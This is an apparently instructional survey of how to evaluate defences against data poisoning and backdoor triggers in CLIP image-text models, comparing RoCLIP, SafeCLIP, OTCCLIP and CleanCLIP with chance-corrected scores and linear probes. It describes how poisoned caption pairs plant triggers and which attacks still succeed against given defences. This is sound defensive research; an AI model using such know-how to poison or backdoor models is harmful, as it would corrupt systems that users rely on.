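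Suppose two defended models each correctly label 540 of 900 test images, none of which show bananas. With the trigger added, both models label 18 of the images "banana", an attack success rate of 2%. The first model still labels 500 of the triggered images correctly, but the second labels only 180 correctly, so accuracy falls from 60% to 55.6% for the first and to 20% for the second. The trigger still makes the second model mislabel most of the images it would otherwise get right, though usually as something other than "banana". That might be enough for an attacker who wants a content filter to miss something.

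A defended model's accuracy on triggered images should be compared with the clean reference model's accuracy on the same images, not with accuracy on clean images. Some triggers degrade the image enough to lower any model's accuracy. In Abdelraheem and colleagues' implementation of the Blended attack, a fifth of each pixel's value comes from random noise. If that noise lowers the clean reference model's accuracy from 60% to 52%, a defended model at 51% has nothing left to repair.

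### Ten datasets and their chance levels

Yang and colleagues tested clean accuracy on ten datasets that have since become a common choice for testing defences that act during pre-training. For each dataset, the table shows the zero-shot accuracy of their undefended model, which they trained on one million image-text pairs. It also shows the chance level, which is one divided by the number of classes, and, in the last column, a corrected score explained below. All three are in per cent.

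| Dataset | Content | Classes | Test images | Chance | Undefended model | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | flower species | 102 | 6,149 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Food-101 | dishes | 101 | 25,250 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | objects and animals | 1,000 | 50,000 | 0.1 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | cat and dog breeds | 37 | 3,669 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| Stanford Cars | car models | 196 | 8,041 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
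| Caltech-101 | objects | 102 | 6,085 | 1.0 | 34.9 | 34.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | small images, broad classes | 10 | 10,000 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 27.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | small images, finer classes | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0 | 7.3 | 6.4 |
| DTD | textures | 47 | 1,880 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| FGVC Aircraft | aircraft models | 100 | 3,333 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Average | | | | | 10.35 | 8.6 |

On five of the ten datasets, the model is hardly better than chance. It labels about 61 flowers correctly, where guessing would get 60, and about 27 aircraft, where guessing would get 33. The margins are larger on Stanford Cars (about 64 against 41), pets (125 against 99) and textures (70 against 40), and may reflect a little real ability. But a defence that brought accuracy on all five datasets to chance would lower the ten-dataset average by only about a quarter of a point.

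Average zero-shot accuracy depends mainly on Caltech-101 and CIFAR-10, which contribute 69.8 of the 103.5 total points (67%). If a defence preserves this average, it therefore mostly preserves accuracy on broad categories such as aeroplanes, faces, cats and trucks.

The near-chance results come from the model's small training set rather than from the datasets. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* gives zero-shot scores for the original CLIP on six of the ten datasets, including 86.2% on the pets dataset and 62.3% on Stanford Cars.

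The weak model is still good enough for measuring attack success, since learning one patch is evidently much easier than learning a thousand kinds of object. When Yang and colleagues tried the trigger on 300 ImageNet photographs, it worked on 78% of them, although the model classified fewer than one in ten ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly.

*Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares its defence with an undefended model whose scores on all ten datasets are identical to those of Yang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues evidently copied the scores instead of retraining the baseline, but they trained their own model for 32 epochs (passes through the data), while Yang and colleagues trained for 24. The higher average that Zhang and colleagues report, 13.1 against 10.35, therefore combines the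 effects of the defence and the training schedule. Over 90% of the gain comes from Caltech-101 and the two CIFAR datasets.

#### Correcting for chance

The corrected score in the table puts guessing at zero and perfect accuracy at 100%. With accuracy $a$ and chance level $c$, it is

$$\frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

The model's raw accuracy is 34.9% on both Caltech-101 and CIFAR-10. After correcting for chance, the scores are 34.3% and 27.7%. The CIFAR-10 score falls further because guessing already gives 10% on that dataset. Caltech-101 and CIFAR-10 now make up 72% of the ten-dataset total because the correction rightly reduces near-chance scores to almost zero, so the average is no more balanced than before.

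For the cost of a defence, a ratio is more useful:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{a_{\text{defended}} - c}{a_{\text{undefended}} - c}$$

If accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 34.9% to 29.9%, the model would lose 5 points, or a seventh of its original accuracy. Since chance is 10%, it would lose a fifth of its original above-chance accuracy of 24.9 points. This second ratio is unreliable when the undefended model is close to guessing. On Flowers-102, the undefended model is only about 0.02 points above chance, so a change of six images would move the ratio by several hundred per cent. The average should exclude such datasets, with a note explaining why.

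Before running any defence, the tester can calculate which datasets are worth keeping. On Food-101, the undefended model is 6.1 points above chance, so losing a fifth of that margin would lower accuracy by 1.2 points. With 25,250 test images, the standard error of the accuracy is 0.16 points, so a loss of that size would be detectable. On DTD, a fifth of the margin is 0.3 points and the standard error is 0.44. That loss is too small to detect reliably, so the tester can drop DTD or use a stronger model.

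#### Uneven classes

Random guessing has an expected accuracy of one divided by the number of classes, but a damaged model may favour one class instead. This makes no difference to accuracy if all classes are the same size. Caltech-101's classes are very uneven, with between 40 and 800 images each according to Niu and colleagues. Yang and colleagues' version has 3,060 training images, which works out at 30 per class and would leave about 770 test images in the largest class. A model that gave every image that label would score 12.7%, far above the nominal 1% chance level.

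Averaging the accuracy of each class, instead of pooling all images, fixes this. A model that always gives the same answer then gets 100% on one class and 0% on the other 101, which averages to about 1%.

Tests on Caltech-101 can also differ in which images and categories they use. Yang and colleagues used 6,085 test images, while Niu and colleagues used 2,465. The dataset's 102nd category is a collection of miscellaneous backgrounds that no class name fits well, and leaving it out changes the score.

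### What image-text retrieval adds

All ten datasets ask the model to choose between short class names. Captions hold much more than that, such as how many dogs there are, what they are doing and what they are sitting on, and a defence could damage the model's grasp of such details without changing its accuracy on "dog". Image-text retrieval tests for this. The tester takes $N$ images with their captions, computes the similarity of every image with every caption, and checks whether each image's own caption comes out near the top:

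$$\text{recall@}K = \frac{\#\{i : t_i \text{ is among the } K \text{ captions most similar to } x_i\}}{N}$$

The columns of the same similarity table show whether each caption is most similar to its own image. With 1,000 pairs, guessing gives a recall@1 of 0.1%. This test doesn't require choosing templates or class names. Because the task is close to what contrastive training optimises, even a fairly weak model may score well above chance.

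Retrieval seems especially worth testing on defences that change how images and captions are paired. In RoCLIP's matching epochs, a photograph of two dogs on a red sofa may be trained against a caption about one dog on a chair, if that is the closest caption in the pool. The model can learn "dog" from this caption as well as from the original, so classification may not get worse, but retrieval also tests the details that differ between the two captions.

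It can also test the backdoor. The tester adds the trigger to the images, includes some captions about the target among the candidates, and counts how often one of those captions ranks first. Real captions mention bananas in many different ways, so a trigger that succeeds here does not depend on the wording of a template. The image-caption pairs should not have been used in pre-training or by the defence, because a model trained on the captions can match them from memory.

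## Testing with linear probes, and reading the two tests together

A linear probe tests the image encoder alone, unlike zero-shot classification and retrieval. This is useful because larger systems typically use CLIP as a frozen encoder, as Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy point out.

### Fitting the probe

The tester repeats these steps for each of the four models:

1. Switch the image encoder to evaluation mode and compute the vector of every training and test image once.
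2. Set aside some of the training images for validation, unless the dataset already has a validation set.
3. Fit a logistic regression to the other training vectors and their correct labels, using several strengths of regularisation, and keep the strength with the highest validation accuracy.
4. Refit at that strength on all the training images, including the validation images.
5. Measure clean accuracy on the test images.
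6. Add the trigger to the test images from every class except the target, compute their vectors with the same encoder, and apply the same classifier to get the attack success rate and the triggered accuracy.

Evaluation mode is important for ResNets because, in training mode, their batch normalisation layers update running averages of the data they process even if the weights are frozen.

Regularisation is a penalty on large weights. With $n$ training images, the probe minimises

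$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{e^{\langle w_{y_i}, f(x_i)\rangle + b_{y_i}}}{\sum_c e^{\langle w_c, f(x_i)\rangle + b_c}} + \lambda\sum_c \lVert w_c\rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Flowers-102 shows why this needs care. It has 2,040 training images in 102 classes, and a CLIP ResNet-50 produces vectors of 1,024 numbers, so the probe has about 104,000 weights. It can fit the training images almost perfectly whether or not it has learned anything general. Radford and colleagues searched a grid of 96 values of $\lambda$ between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁶. The tester should run the search separately for each model, because a defence can change how the vectors are spread out. The choice should rest on clean accuracy alone, since a real user wouldn't have the trigger.

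Published probes differ in which vectors they use and how many images they are fitted on, and both affect the scores. For vision transformers, Radford and colleagues used the vectors from before the final linear map into the space shared with text. A probe on those vectors can do anything that a probe on the mapped vectors can, and sometimes more, because the map may discard information. For a comparison with zero-shot accuracy, it is better to fit the probe on the vectors that the zero-shot test uses. *CyCLIP* (2022), which proposes a variant of CLIP's loss, fits its ImageNet probe on 50,000 images and reports 35.9% accuracy for an ordinary CLIP model. Radford and colleagues got 73.3% with the same type of image encoder, but they fitted the probe on all 1.28 million ImageNet training images and also had far more pre-training data.

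A newly fitted probe can compensate for a rotation of the image vectors, and also for any other invertible linear change. If a defence multiplies every vector by an invertible matrix $A$, a probe with weights $A^{-\top}w$ gives exactly the old scores, because

$$\langle A^{-\top}w,\ A f(x)\rangle = \langle w, f(x)\rangle$$

But if $A$ shrinks some direction to zero, no probe weights can recover the information in it. Shrinking a direction almost to zero has nearly the same effect, because the probe would need very large weights to use it and the penalty discourages them. A fall in probe accuracy therefore means that the encoder has lost features, or at least that a linear classifier can no longer use them.

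### A new classifier does not remove the backdoor

A linear classifier trained only on clean, correctly labelled images can still inherit a backdoor from its encoder. Bansal and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-50 that they had pre-trained with 1,500 BadNet images. They froze the encoder and fitted a linear classifier to clean ImageNet data, and the trigger still sent 89.81% of images to the target label. After CleanCLIP, a new probe had an attack success rate of 3.73%, and clean accuracy stayed at about 40%. The zero-shot attack success rates were 99.94% before CleanCLIP and 10.46% after.

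The probe probably acquires the backdoor from photographs of real bananas. Pre-training pulled both banana photographs and triggered photographs towards captions about bananas, so their vectors have something in common. The probe learns from clean photographs that this common part indicates a banana, and adding the trigger to a photograph of a dog produces the same part in its vector. In a poisoned model, Bansal and colleagues measured a squared distance of 1.5 between triggered images and clean images of the target class, which is a cosine of only 0.25. Even a weak resemblance to bananas can be enough, because the trigger also removes most of the information about the dog from the vector.

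The encoder has to stay frozen while the tester fits the probe, because fine-tuning the encoder on labelled images erases the backdoor. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on just 5,000 ImageNet images cut the attack success rate to 0%, although clean accuracy was then only 12.4%. A bug that lets the encoder update could therefore make any defence look perfect. The tester can prevent this by computing all the vectors in advance.

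A probe can predict only the classes it was trained on. Stanford Cars has no banana class, and the tester can't add one by writing a sentence, as they could in the zero-shot test. The tester could add banana photographs from another dataset, but the probe might separate them from the cars by their framing or image quality. It is simpler to check which classes the probe assigns to the triggered images. A working backdoor gives these images similar vectors, so the probe will tend to assign most of them to a few car models, and triggered accuracy will be far below that of the clean reference model.

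The probe is particularly relevant for defences that train on images without their captions. *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2024) introduces SafeCLIP, a pre-training defence that does this for image-text pairs it classifies as risky. An attacker could add triggers to correctly captioned pictures of the target class, hoping that the image-only training would group them together. Yang and colleagues tried this attack and found a 0% success rate with a probe, but they give no rate for an undefended model, so it is unclear whether the attack would have worked without SafeCLIP.

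### One comparison read both ways

The same paper compares an undefended CLIP model with RoCLIP, the three researchers' earlier defence, using both tests on ten datasets. All the models are ResNet-50s pre-trained on Conceptual Captions. These are the accuracies in per cent, with the changes in percentage points:

| Dataset | Zero-shot, undefended | Zero-shot, RoCLIP | Change | Probe, undefended | Probe, RoCLIP | Change |
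|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 50.8 | 21.9 | −28.9 | 80.2 | 66.5 | −13.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.2 | 24.2 | −24.0 | 77.8 | 67.1 | −10.7 |
| ImageNet | 19.4 | 5.8 | −13.6 | 33.2 | 21.8 | −11.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.9 | 6.3 | −12.6 | 54.7 | 45.9 | −8.8 |
| Flowers-102 | 16.7 | 6.8 | −9.9 | 100 | 91.2 | −8.8 |
| Food-101 | 13.0 | 5.5 | −7.5 | 54.8 | 47.9 | −6.9 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 3.3 | 2.6 | −0.7 | 58.8 | 47.8 | −11.0 |
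| Stanford Cars | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 18.8 | 17.4 | −1.4 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 1.0 | 1.1 | +0.1 | 28.5 | 23.3 | −5.2 |
| DTD | 3.7 | 4.6 | +0.9 | 58.4 | 53.5 | −4.9 |
| Average | | | −9.7 | | | −8.3 |

Zero-shot accuracy falls by 9.7 points on average, with changes ranging from a loss of 28.9 points to a gain of 0.9. The average loss is 16.1 points on the first six datasets, where the undefended model is well above chance, and less than 0.1 on the last four. Going by the zero-shot results alone, RoCLIP makes the model worse at recognising broad categories but not pets, cars, aircraft or textures.

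The probe results contradict this. Accuracy falls by 11.0 points on pets, more than on CIFAR-10, and by about 5 points each on aircraft and textures. The undefended model's zero-shot scores on these datasets were so close to chance that they could hardly fall. Only the 1.4-point drop on cars leaves much doubt. It is about 2.3 standard errors, treating the two models' results as independent, while the other three drops are at least 3.

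The loss is proportionally much larger in the zero-shot test than with the probe, although the two averages are similar. On the first six datasets, RoCLIP keeps 30% to 42% of the undefended model's above-chance accuracy in the zero-shot test, and 66% to 91% with the probe. The match between images and text therefore seems to have suffered more than the image features. The two tests don't fully separate these effects, because a newly fitted probe, unlike a fixed set of class descriptions, can partly make up for weaker features.

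The numbers also don't isolate the effect of RoCLIP's caption matching. Yang and colleagues trained RoCLIP for 24 epochs, because longer training makes attacks on it more successful, and the other models for 48. RoCLIP also used matched captions in every second epoch, so it saw images with their own captions in only about 12 epochs. Training an undefended model for 24 epochs would have shown how much of the loss comes from shorter training.

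#### Checking a near-chance score

A probe can also help explain why a zero-shot score is low. The undefended model scores 3.3% on pets zero-shot and 58.8% with a probe, so its image encoder can tell many breeds apart, but the model can't match them to their names. *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023) also reports near-random zero-shot results on pets after training on Conceptual Captions, and attributes them to the limits of that dataset. Its captions may not name many breeds. However, a vision transformer in *Improving CLIP Training with Language Rewrites* (2023) reached 12.8% on pets after training on the same dataset, so a higher score is possible.

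The low score on textures probably has a different cause. The ordinary CLIP model in *CyCLIP* has the same type of image encoder and the same training data, and its probe accuracy on DTD is almost identical (59.0% against 58.4%), but its zero-shot accuracy is much higher (14.7% against 3.7%). Because the image encoders are so similar, the most likely explanations for the gap are different class names or templates, a weaker text encoder, or a mistake in the evaluation. When a model does well with a probe but no better than chance zero-shot, the tester should check the class names before dropping the dataset.

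### The four combinations

Each test can show a loss or not, which gives four possible results for a dataset:

| Zero-shot accuracy | Probe accuracy | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| holds | holds | The image features and their match with text have both survived, at least for these classes. |
| falls | holds | The features are still there, but the class descriptions no longer match them as well. |
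| holds | falls | The encoder has lost features that the descriptions made little use of, or zero-shot accuracy was already near chance. |
| falls | falls | The encoder has lost features, and the match with text may have suffered too. |

SafeCLIP's accuracy holds on both tests. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, its average is 0.9 points above the undefended model's with zero-shot classification and 0.5 points above it with linear probes. RoCLIP's linear-probe accuracy falls on pets while its zero-shot accuracy holds, and both fall on CIFAR-10.

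The 2023 RoCLIP paper reports a case where only zero-shot accuracy fell. In pre-training on one million pairs, RoCLIP lowered average zero-shot accuracy across ten datasets from 10.4% to 9.3% but raised average linear-probe accuracy from 48.8% to 54.7%. The encoder's features had improved overall, but the model was slightly worse at matching them to class names. This version of RoCLIP swapped captions less often than the one in the 2024 comparison.

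Experiments without an attack support the idea that changes to the text mainly affect the zero-shot test. *Improving CLIP Training with Language Rewrites* used a language model to reword the captions of a 12-million-pair dataset. Average accuracy on 15 datasets rose from 38.8% to 46.2% in the zero-shot test, but only from 79.4% to 80.5% with linear probes. In another experiment, using an existing language model with frozen weights as the text encoder lowered zero-shot accuracy to 24.5% and probe accuracy to 74.9%. Probe accuracy still changed a little because the image encoder learns from the text during training.

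Papers about defences that fine-tune a model mostly report zero-shot results, so explanations of a loss in accuracy are often inferred. When Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned with only the objective that trains each encoder separately, zero-shot accuracy fell by nearly a third, and they concluded that the model had forgotten how images and text match. This is plausible, since nothing in that objective maintains the match, but damaged image features could have caused the same fall, and they report no probe for this model. Their probe result for CleanCLIP doesn't show which explanation is right, because that model had lost only one point of zero-shot accuracy and the probe covers only ImageNet.

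The same uncertainty applies to TBAR, the defence that subtracts an estimate of the trigger's effect from the weights. Abdelraheem and colleagues report that removing the BadNet backdoor lowered accuracy on the scene dataset SUN397 from 74.4% to 70.7%. The text encoder supplies the class weights in this test, so the result alone cannot show whether the subtraction removed useful features or only moved the image vectors away from the right descriptions. Someone who plans to use the image encoder on its own would need to know the difference. Fitting a probe to the image vectors from before and after the subtraction would show which had happened and take little compute.

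### Near-perfect probe scores on Flowers-102

In the RoCLIP comparison, the undefended model's linear probe scores 100% on Flowers-102, which is hard to believe. Allowing for rounding, that means at most three mistakes on 6,149 test images. In the earlier experiments with one million pairs, the undefended model's probe scored 99.5% on Flowers-102 but only 44.9% on food and 12.9% on cars.

Much stronger models have scored lower. In Radford and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's ResNet-50, trained on 400 million pairs, scored 96.1% on Flowers-102. They also trained two ResNet-50s on about 15 million pairs each, which scored 89.8% and 94.4%. The much larger ViT-L/14 reached 99.2%, and some models pre-trained on large sets of labelled images did slightly better. Such a score is therefore possible, but very unlikely for a small model trained on one to three million web captions.

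*CyCLIP* is the closest comparison, since it uses the same type of encoder, the same pre-training dataset and the same numbers of training and test images for flowers. Its ordinary CLIP model scores 83.5% on flowers. On the other nine datasets, that model's probe scores are within 2.7 points of those of Yang and colleagues' undefended model. A 16.5-point gap on flowers alone suggests a difference in how that dataset was evaluated rather than a better encoder.

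An overlap between training and test images would explain it. Flowers-102 has 1,020 images for training, 1,020 for validation and 6,149 for testing. The 2,040 training images in these experiments are evidently the training and validation sets combined. If the code then loaded the validation set as the test set, the probe would have been tested on images it had already seen with their labels, and with 104,000 weights it could easily have memorised them. An overlap would not affect the zero-shot test, which involves no training, and the zero-shot scores on flowers are similar in the two papers (16.7% and 13.7%). The overlap is a guess, and another fault specific to this dataset could have the same effect. The code can't have tested on the training images of every dataset, because Caltech-101 has only 3,060 training images and would then also have scored close to 100%.

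The anomaly hardly changes the comparison with RoCLIP, where the average probe loss is 8.2 points without Flowers-102 and 8.3 with it. It matters more in the experiments with one million pairs, where the undefended model, RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and Zhang and colleagues' defence all score between 99.2% and 99.8%. With scores that high, Flowers-102 can't show whether any of the defences improved or damaged the encoder. Testers can check for an overlap in a new test by searching for test images whose vectors are identical to those of training images.

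## Defences applied while the model is first trained

Yang and colleagues found that one epoch of ordinary training is enough to plant an attack when 0.01% of the image-caption pairs are poisoned, so a defence applied during pre-training has little time to work. The defender doesn't know which pairs are poisoned, but can use the fact that a poisoned caption usually doesn't describe its image. RoCLIP and OTCCLIP swap captions, SafeCLIP keeps doubtful captions away from their images, and CASCADE discards suspicious pairs before training starts.

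### RoCLIP: captions from a pool

Early in training, the similarity between an image and its caption rises faster for clean pairs than for poisoned ones. Yang and colleagues explain this by the company each pair keeps. Thousands of other dog photos and dog captions push the encoders in the same direction as a clean dog pair, but a triggered dog photo with a banana caption gets little such help. RoCLIP uses this head start as follows:

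1. Fill a queue, called the pool, with the vectors of random captions, about 2% as many as there are training pairs.
2. Distort every image (by cropping, flipping, blurring or changing the colours) and every caption (by swapping, deleting or replacing words).
3. In two epochs out of three, train on the distorted pairs with the ordinary contrastive loss.
4. In every third epoch, find the pool caption most similar to each image and use it instead of the image's own caption.
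5. After each batch in a matching epoch, add the batch's captions to the pool and drop the oldest ones.

If $p_{m(j)}$ is the pool vector closest to image $j$, the loss in a matching epoch is the contrastive loss with $p_{m(j)}$ in place of the caption's vector:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RoCLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\langle f(x_j),\,p_{m(j)}\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\langle f(x_j),\,p_{m(k)}\rangle/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{\langle f(x_j),\,p_{m(j)}\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\langle f(x_k),\,p_{m(j)}\rangle/\tau}}\right]$$

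A triggered dog photo will probably be closest to a caption about a dog, so the matching epoch pulls it back towards "dog". This works only until the model learns the trigger. Once triggered photos are close to "banana", their nearest captions in the pool are also about bananas, so matching strengthens the backdoor.

The main experiment used one million pairs from Conceptual Captions, 150 of which (0.015%) had a trigger patch. The attack success rate fell from 78% to 0%. Average zero-shot accuracy fell by 1.1 points, mostly because of drops on CIFAR-10, Caltech-101 and ImageNet. Linear-probe accuracy rose most on CIFAR-100 (12.0 points), Food-101 (9.2) and CIFAR-10 (8.5), and fell only on Flowers-102, by 0.3 points.

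#### What the pool does and what augmentation does

It would be odd if training on the wrong captions improved an image encoder, and a smaller experiment shows that it didn't. Yang and colleagues trained models on 100,000 pairs with the pool, with the distortions (augmentation), with both and with neither. All figures are in per cent:

| | Neither | Pool alone | Augmentation alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
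| Probe accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 62.1 | 60.1 | 72.9 | 67.1 |
| Probe accuracy, CIFAR-100 | 37.4 | 36.5 | 48.4 | 39.6 |
| Attack success, trigger patch | 42.3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Attack success, targeted poisoning | 75 | 0 | 12.5 | 0 |

Augmentation alone adds about 11 points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Matching captions from the pool lowers the score by 2.0 and 0.9 points when used alone, and by 5.8 and 8.8 points when added to augmentation. So the whole gain comes from augmentation, and caption matching removes about half of it on CIFAR-10 and most of it on CIFAR-100. A pool ten times larger recovers only 0.8 and 1.5 points.

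Either component alone is enough to defend against the patch. Random cropping often cuts off a patch in the corner, which may be one reason augmentation did so well. The pool makes a visible difference only against targeted poisoning, the attack without a trigger. The 12.5% figure for that attack comes from very few images.

RoCLIP also reduced the success rate of three other attacks to below 1%: Blended (from 28.0%), WaNet (from 43.4%) and label-consistent (from 97.3%). The pool is unlikely to explain the last result, because the triggered pictures in that attack show the target. A better-matching caption would still mention the target, so the trigger would still be paired with the right word. Augmentation is probably responsible, but none of these attacks was tested with augmentation alone.

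### Why two papers disagree about RoCLIP

RoCLIP raised the average probe score by 5.9 points in its own paper and lowered it by 8.3 points in the SafeCLIP paper, although the same three researchers wrote both papers. The two comparisons differed in how often RoCLIP matched captions, how long each model trained, and the amount of data.

An appendix to the RoCLIP paper helps to separate them, because it also gives CIFAR results for matching in every second epoch on the original million pairs. Here they are next to the results from the SafeCLIP paper, as probe accuracies in per cent:

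| | RoCLIP paper, every third epoch | RoCLIP paper, every second epoch | SafeCLIP paper, every second epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 1 million | 1 million | 3 million |
| Epochs, RoCLIP | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Epochs, undefended | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| CIFAR-10, RoCLIP | 79.0 | 69.7 | 67.1 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 70.5 | 70.5 | 77.8 |
| CIFAR-100, RoCLIP | 57.8 | 46.6 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-100, undefended | 45.8 | 45.8 | 54.7 |

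On CIFAR-10, RoCLIP goes from 8.5 points ahead of the undefended model to 10.7 points behind it, a swing of 19.2 points. The higher matching frequency accounts for 9.3 of these points and the better undefended model for 7.3. The remaining 2.6 come from RoCLIP doing slightly worse with three times the data. The results on CIFAR-100 are similar, with a swing of 20.8 points, of which 11.2 come from the matching frequency and 8.9 from the undefended model.

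The undefended model did better in the SafeCLIP paper than in the RoCLIP paper because it had three times the data and twice the epochs, and no run separates the effects of the two. In the SafeCLIP paper, the undefended model was trained on images paired with their own captions about 144 million times, compared with only about 36 million for RoCLIP. In the RoCLIP paper, the undefended model had 24 million such pairings and RoCLIP had 16 million.

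Neither average is a good estimate of how much caption matching lowers accuracy, because the gain includes the effect of augmentation and the loss includes the effect of a shorter training run. The ablation on 100,000 pairs is a fairer comparison, and in it caption matching lowers accuracy by 6 to 9 points on the two CIFAR datasets. The drop may well be different with more data.

The papers also report conflicting results on security. Yang and colleagues report that, with matching in every second epoch, targeted poisoning succeeded against RoCLIP at most 12.5% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned. In an early version of the SafeCLIP paper, 100 poisoned captions per target image (0.01% of the data) were enough for a 93.75% success rate against RoCLIP. Longer training may explain part of the difference, as the models in the SafeCLIP paper trained for 32 epochs instead of 24.

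### SafeCLIP: safe and risky pairs

An alternative to swapping captions is to discard pairs whose image and caption don't match, but filtering with the model being trained works badly because it is already learning from the poisoned pairs. Yang and colleagues tried this after one epoch, using their knowledge of which pairs were poisoned to set a threshold that caught 75% of them. The filter also discarded 15.7% of the clean pairs when 0.005% of the data was poisoned, and 98.3% when 0.1% was poisoned.

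SafeCLIP prepares the model first, so that poisoned pairs stand out when it measures similarity:

1. For five epochs, train the image encoder on images alone and the text encoder on captions alone.
2. Train for one epoch with the contrastive loss, at a hundredth of the normal learning rate.
3. Compute the similarity of every image with its caption, and fit a mixture of two Gaussian (bell-shaped) curves to the results.
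4. Put the pairs that very probably belong to the curve with the higher mean into the safe set, and all others into the risky set.
5. Train on the safe set with the contrastive loss, and on the risky set with the separate losses from step 1.
6. Before each further epoch, rank the pairs again and enlarge the safe set by 1% of the data.

The loss in step 1 never compares an image with a caption. It takes an image's vector $z_i$, finds the most similar vector $\text{NN}(z_i)$ in a pool of other images, and pulls that towards a distorted copy $z_i^+$ of the original image:

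$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{single}} = -\log\frac{e^{\langle \text{NN}(z_i),\,z_i^+\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\langle \text{NN}(z_i),\,z_k^+\rangle/\tau}}$$

The text encoder is trained the same way on captions. Photos of dogs end up near each other, as do captions about bananas, so a triggered dog photo starts far from its false caption about bananas. Using a neighbour instead of a second copy of the same image also keeps the triggered images from forming their own tight cluster.

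In step 4, a pair with similarity $s$ has this probability of belonging to the higher curve:

$$p_{\text{clean}}(s) = \frac{\phi_1\,\mathcal{N}(s;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\phi_1\,\mathcal{N}(s;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)+\phi_2\,\mathcal{N}(s;\mu_2,\sigma_2^2)}$$

Here $\phi$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the weight, mean and standard deviation of each curve. Suppose the higher curve has mean 0.30 and weight 0.2, the lower one has mean 0.15 and weight 0.8, and both have standard deviation 0.05. A pair with similarity 0.30 then has a probability of 0.96 and would normally count as safe. At similarity 0.22 the probability is only 0.16, so the pair is risky. Most risky pairs are perfectly clean, which is why SafeCLIP goes on using their images and captions separately. The training loss is

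$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SafeCLIP}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}(\text{safe}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{single}}(\text{risky})$$

The brief contrastive epoch in step 2 could teach the model the backdoor, because it includes the poisoned pairs. Yang and colleagues tested whether the epoch is necessary by counting how many of 1,600 poisoned pairs ranked among the 30% of pairs with the highest similarity. After the full warm-up, 0.8% of them did. Without the contrastive epoch, 27.5% did, close to the 30% expected from a random ranking, because the two encoders had not yet been aligned. With two such epochs, 6.8% did, because the model had begun to learn the poisoned pairs.

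With 0.05% of the data poisoned, SafeCLIP's safe set after the warm-up contained 17.8% of the 3 million Conceptual Captions pairs, and only 0.0006% of those were poisoned. Growing by one percentage point per epoch, the set would reach about 60% of the data over 48 epochs, so SafeCLIP never trains on a large share of the images together with their captions.

SafeCLIP seems to lose little accuracy. In the 3-million-pair comparison, it scored slightly higher than the undefended model on both tests. The early version of the SafeCLIP paper reports larger gains on one million pairs, 1.4 points zero-shot and 2.6 points with a linear probe, but it takes its undefended scores from the RoCLIP paper. The undefended model there trained for 24 epochs and SafeCLIP for 32, and SafeCLIP also augments the safe pairs, so the gains are not clearly due to the defence.

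In the same early tests, 500 poisoned images among a million pairs gave an attack success rate of 100% without a defence and 0% with SafeCLIP. Yang and colleagues also trained a model on the poisoned data with CleanCLIP's loss, which combines contrastive and single-encoder training on every pair. The trigger still worked on 63.3% of images. Single-encoder training is evidently not enough if the model also learns to match the poisoned images to their captions.

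SafeCLIP has a stated limit at a poison rate of 0.5%, where the warm-up no longer separated most of the poisoned pairs from the clean ones.

Reports differ on how much training time SafeCLIP adds. Yang and colleagues put the increase at 30%. Zhang and colleagues measured 4 hours 11 minutes per epoch for SafeCLIP and 1 hour 23 minutes for RoCLIP, and *When Modalities Fail to Tango* also found that SafeCLIP took about three times as long as RoCLIP. RoCLIP adds about 6% to ordinary training time, according to its own paper, so a tester should allow for SafeCLIP adding much more than 30%.

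### OTCCLIP: matching patches to words

RoCLIP chooses a new caption by comparing one vector for the whole image with one for the whole caption. Zhang and colleagues argue that this overlooks details, so their method, OTCCLIP, compares parts of the image with parts of the caption. The image encoder produces a vector for each patch of the image, and the text encoder produces one for each token (a word or part of a word). Optimal transport measures how well the two sets of vectors match.

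Imagine that every patch holds an equal share of some material, which has to be moved to the tokens so that each token receives an equal share. Moving a unit from patch $u$ to token $v$ costs $1 - s_{uv}$, where $s_{uv}$ is their similarity. If $T_{uv}$ is the amount moved, the cost of the best plan is

$$M = \min_{T}\ \sum_{u,v} T_{uv}(1-s_{uv}) + \lambda\sum_{u,v}T_{uv}\log T_{uv}$$

The second term spreads the material out a little, which allows a fast iterative solution called the Sinkhorn algorithm.

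For example, an image might have two patches, a dog and some grass, and its caption two words, "dog" and "lawn". If the similarities are 0.8 for the dog and "dog", 0.7 for the grass and "lawn", and 0.3 or less for the other combinations, the best plan moves the dog patch's half of the weight to "dog" and the grass patch's half to "lawn". Without the second term, the total is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25. If the caption were "ripe banana", all similarities might be 0.3 or less, and the total would then be at least 0.7 under any plan.

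In every second epoch, OTCCLIP gives each image the cheapest caption from a pool of 10,000. Its loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{between}} + 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{within}}$$

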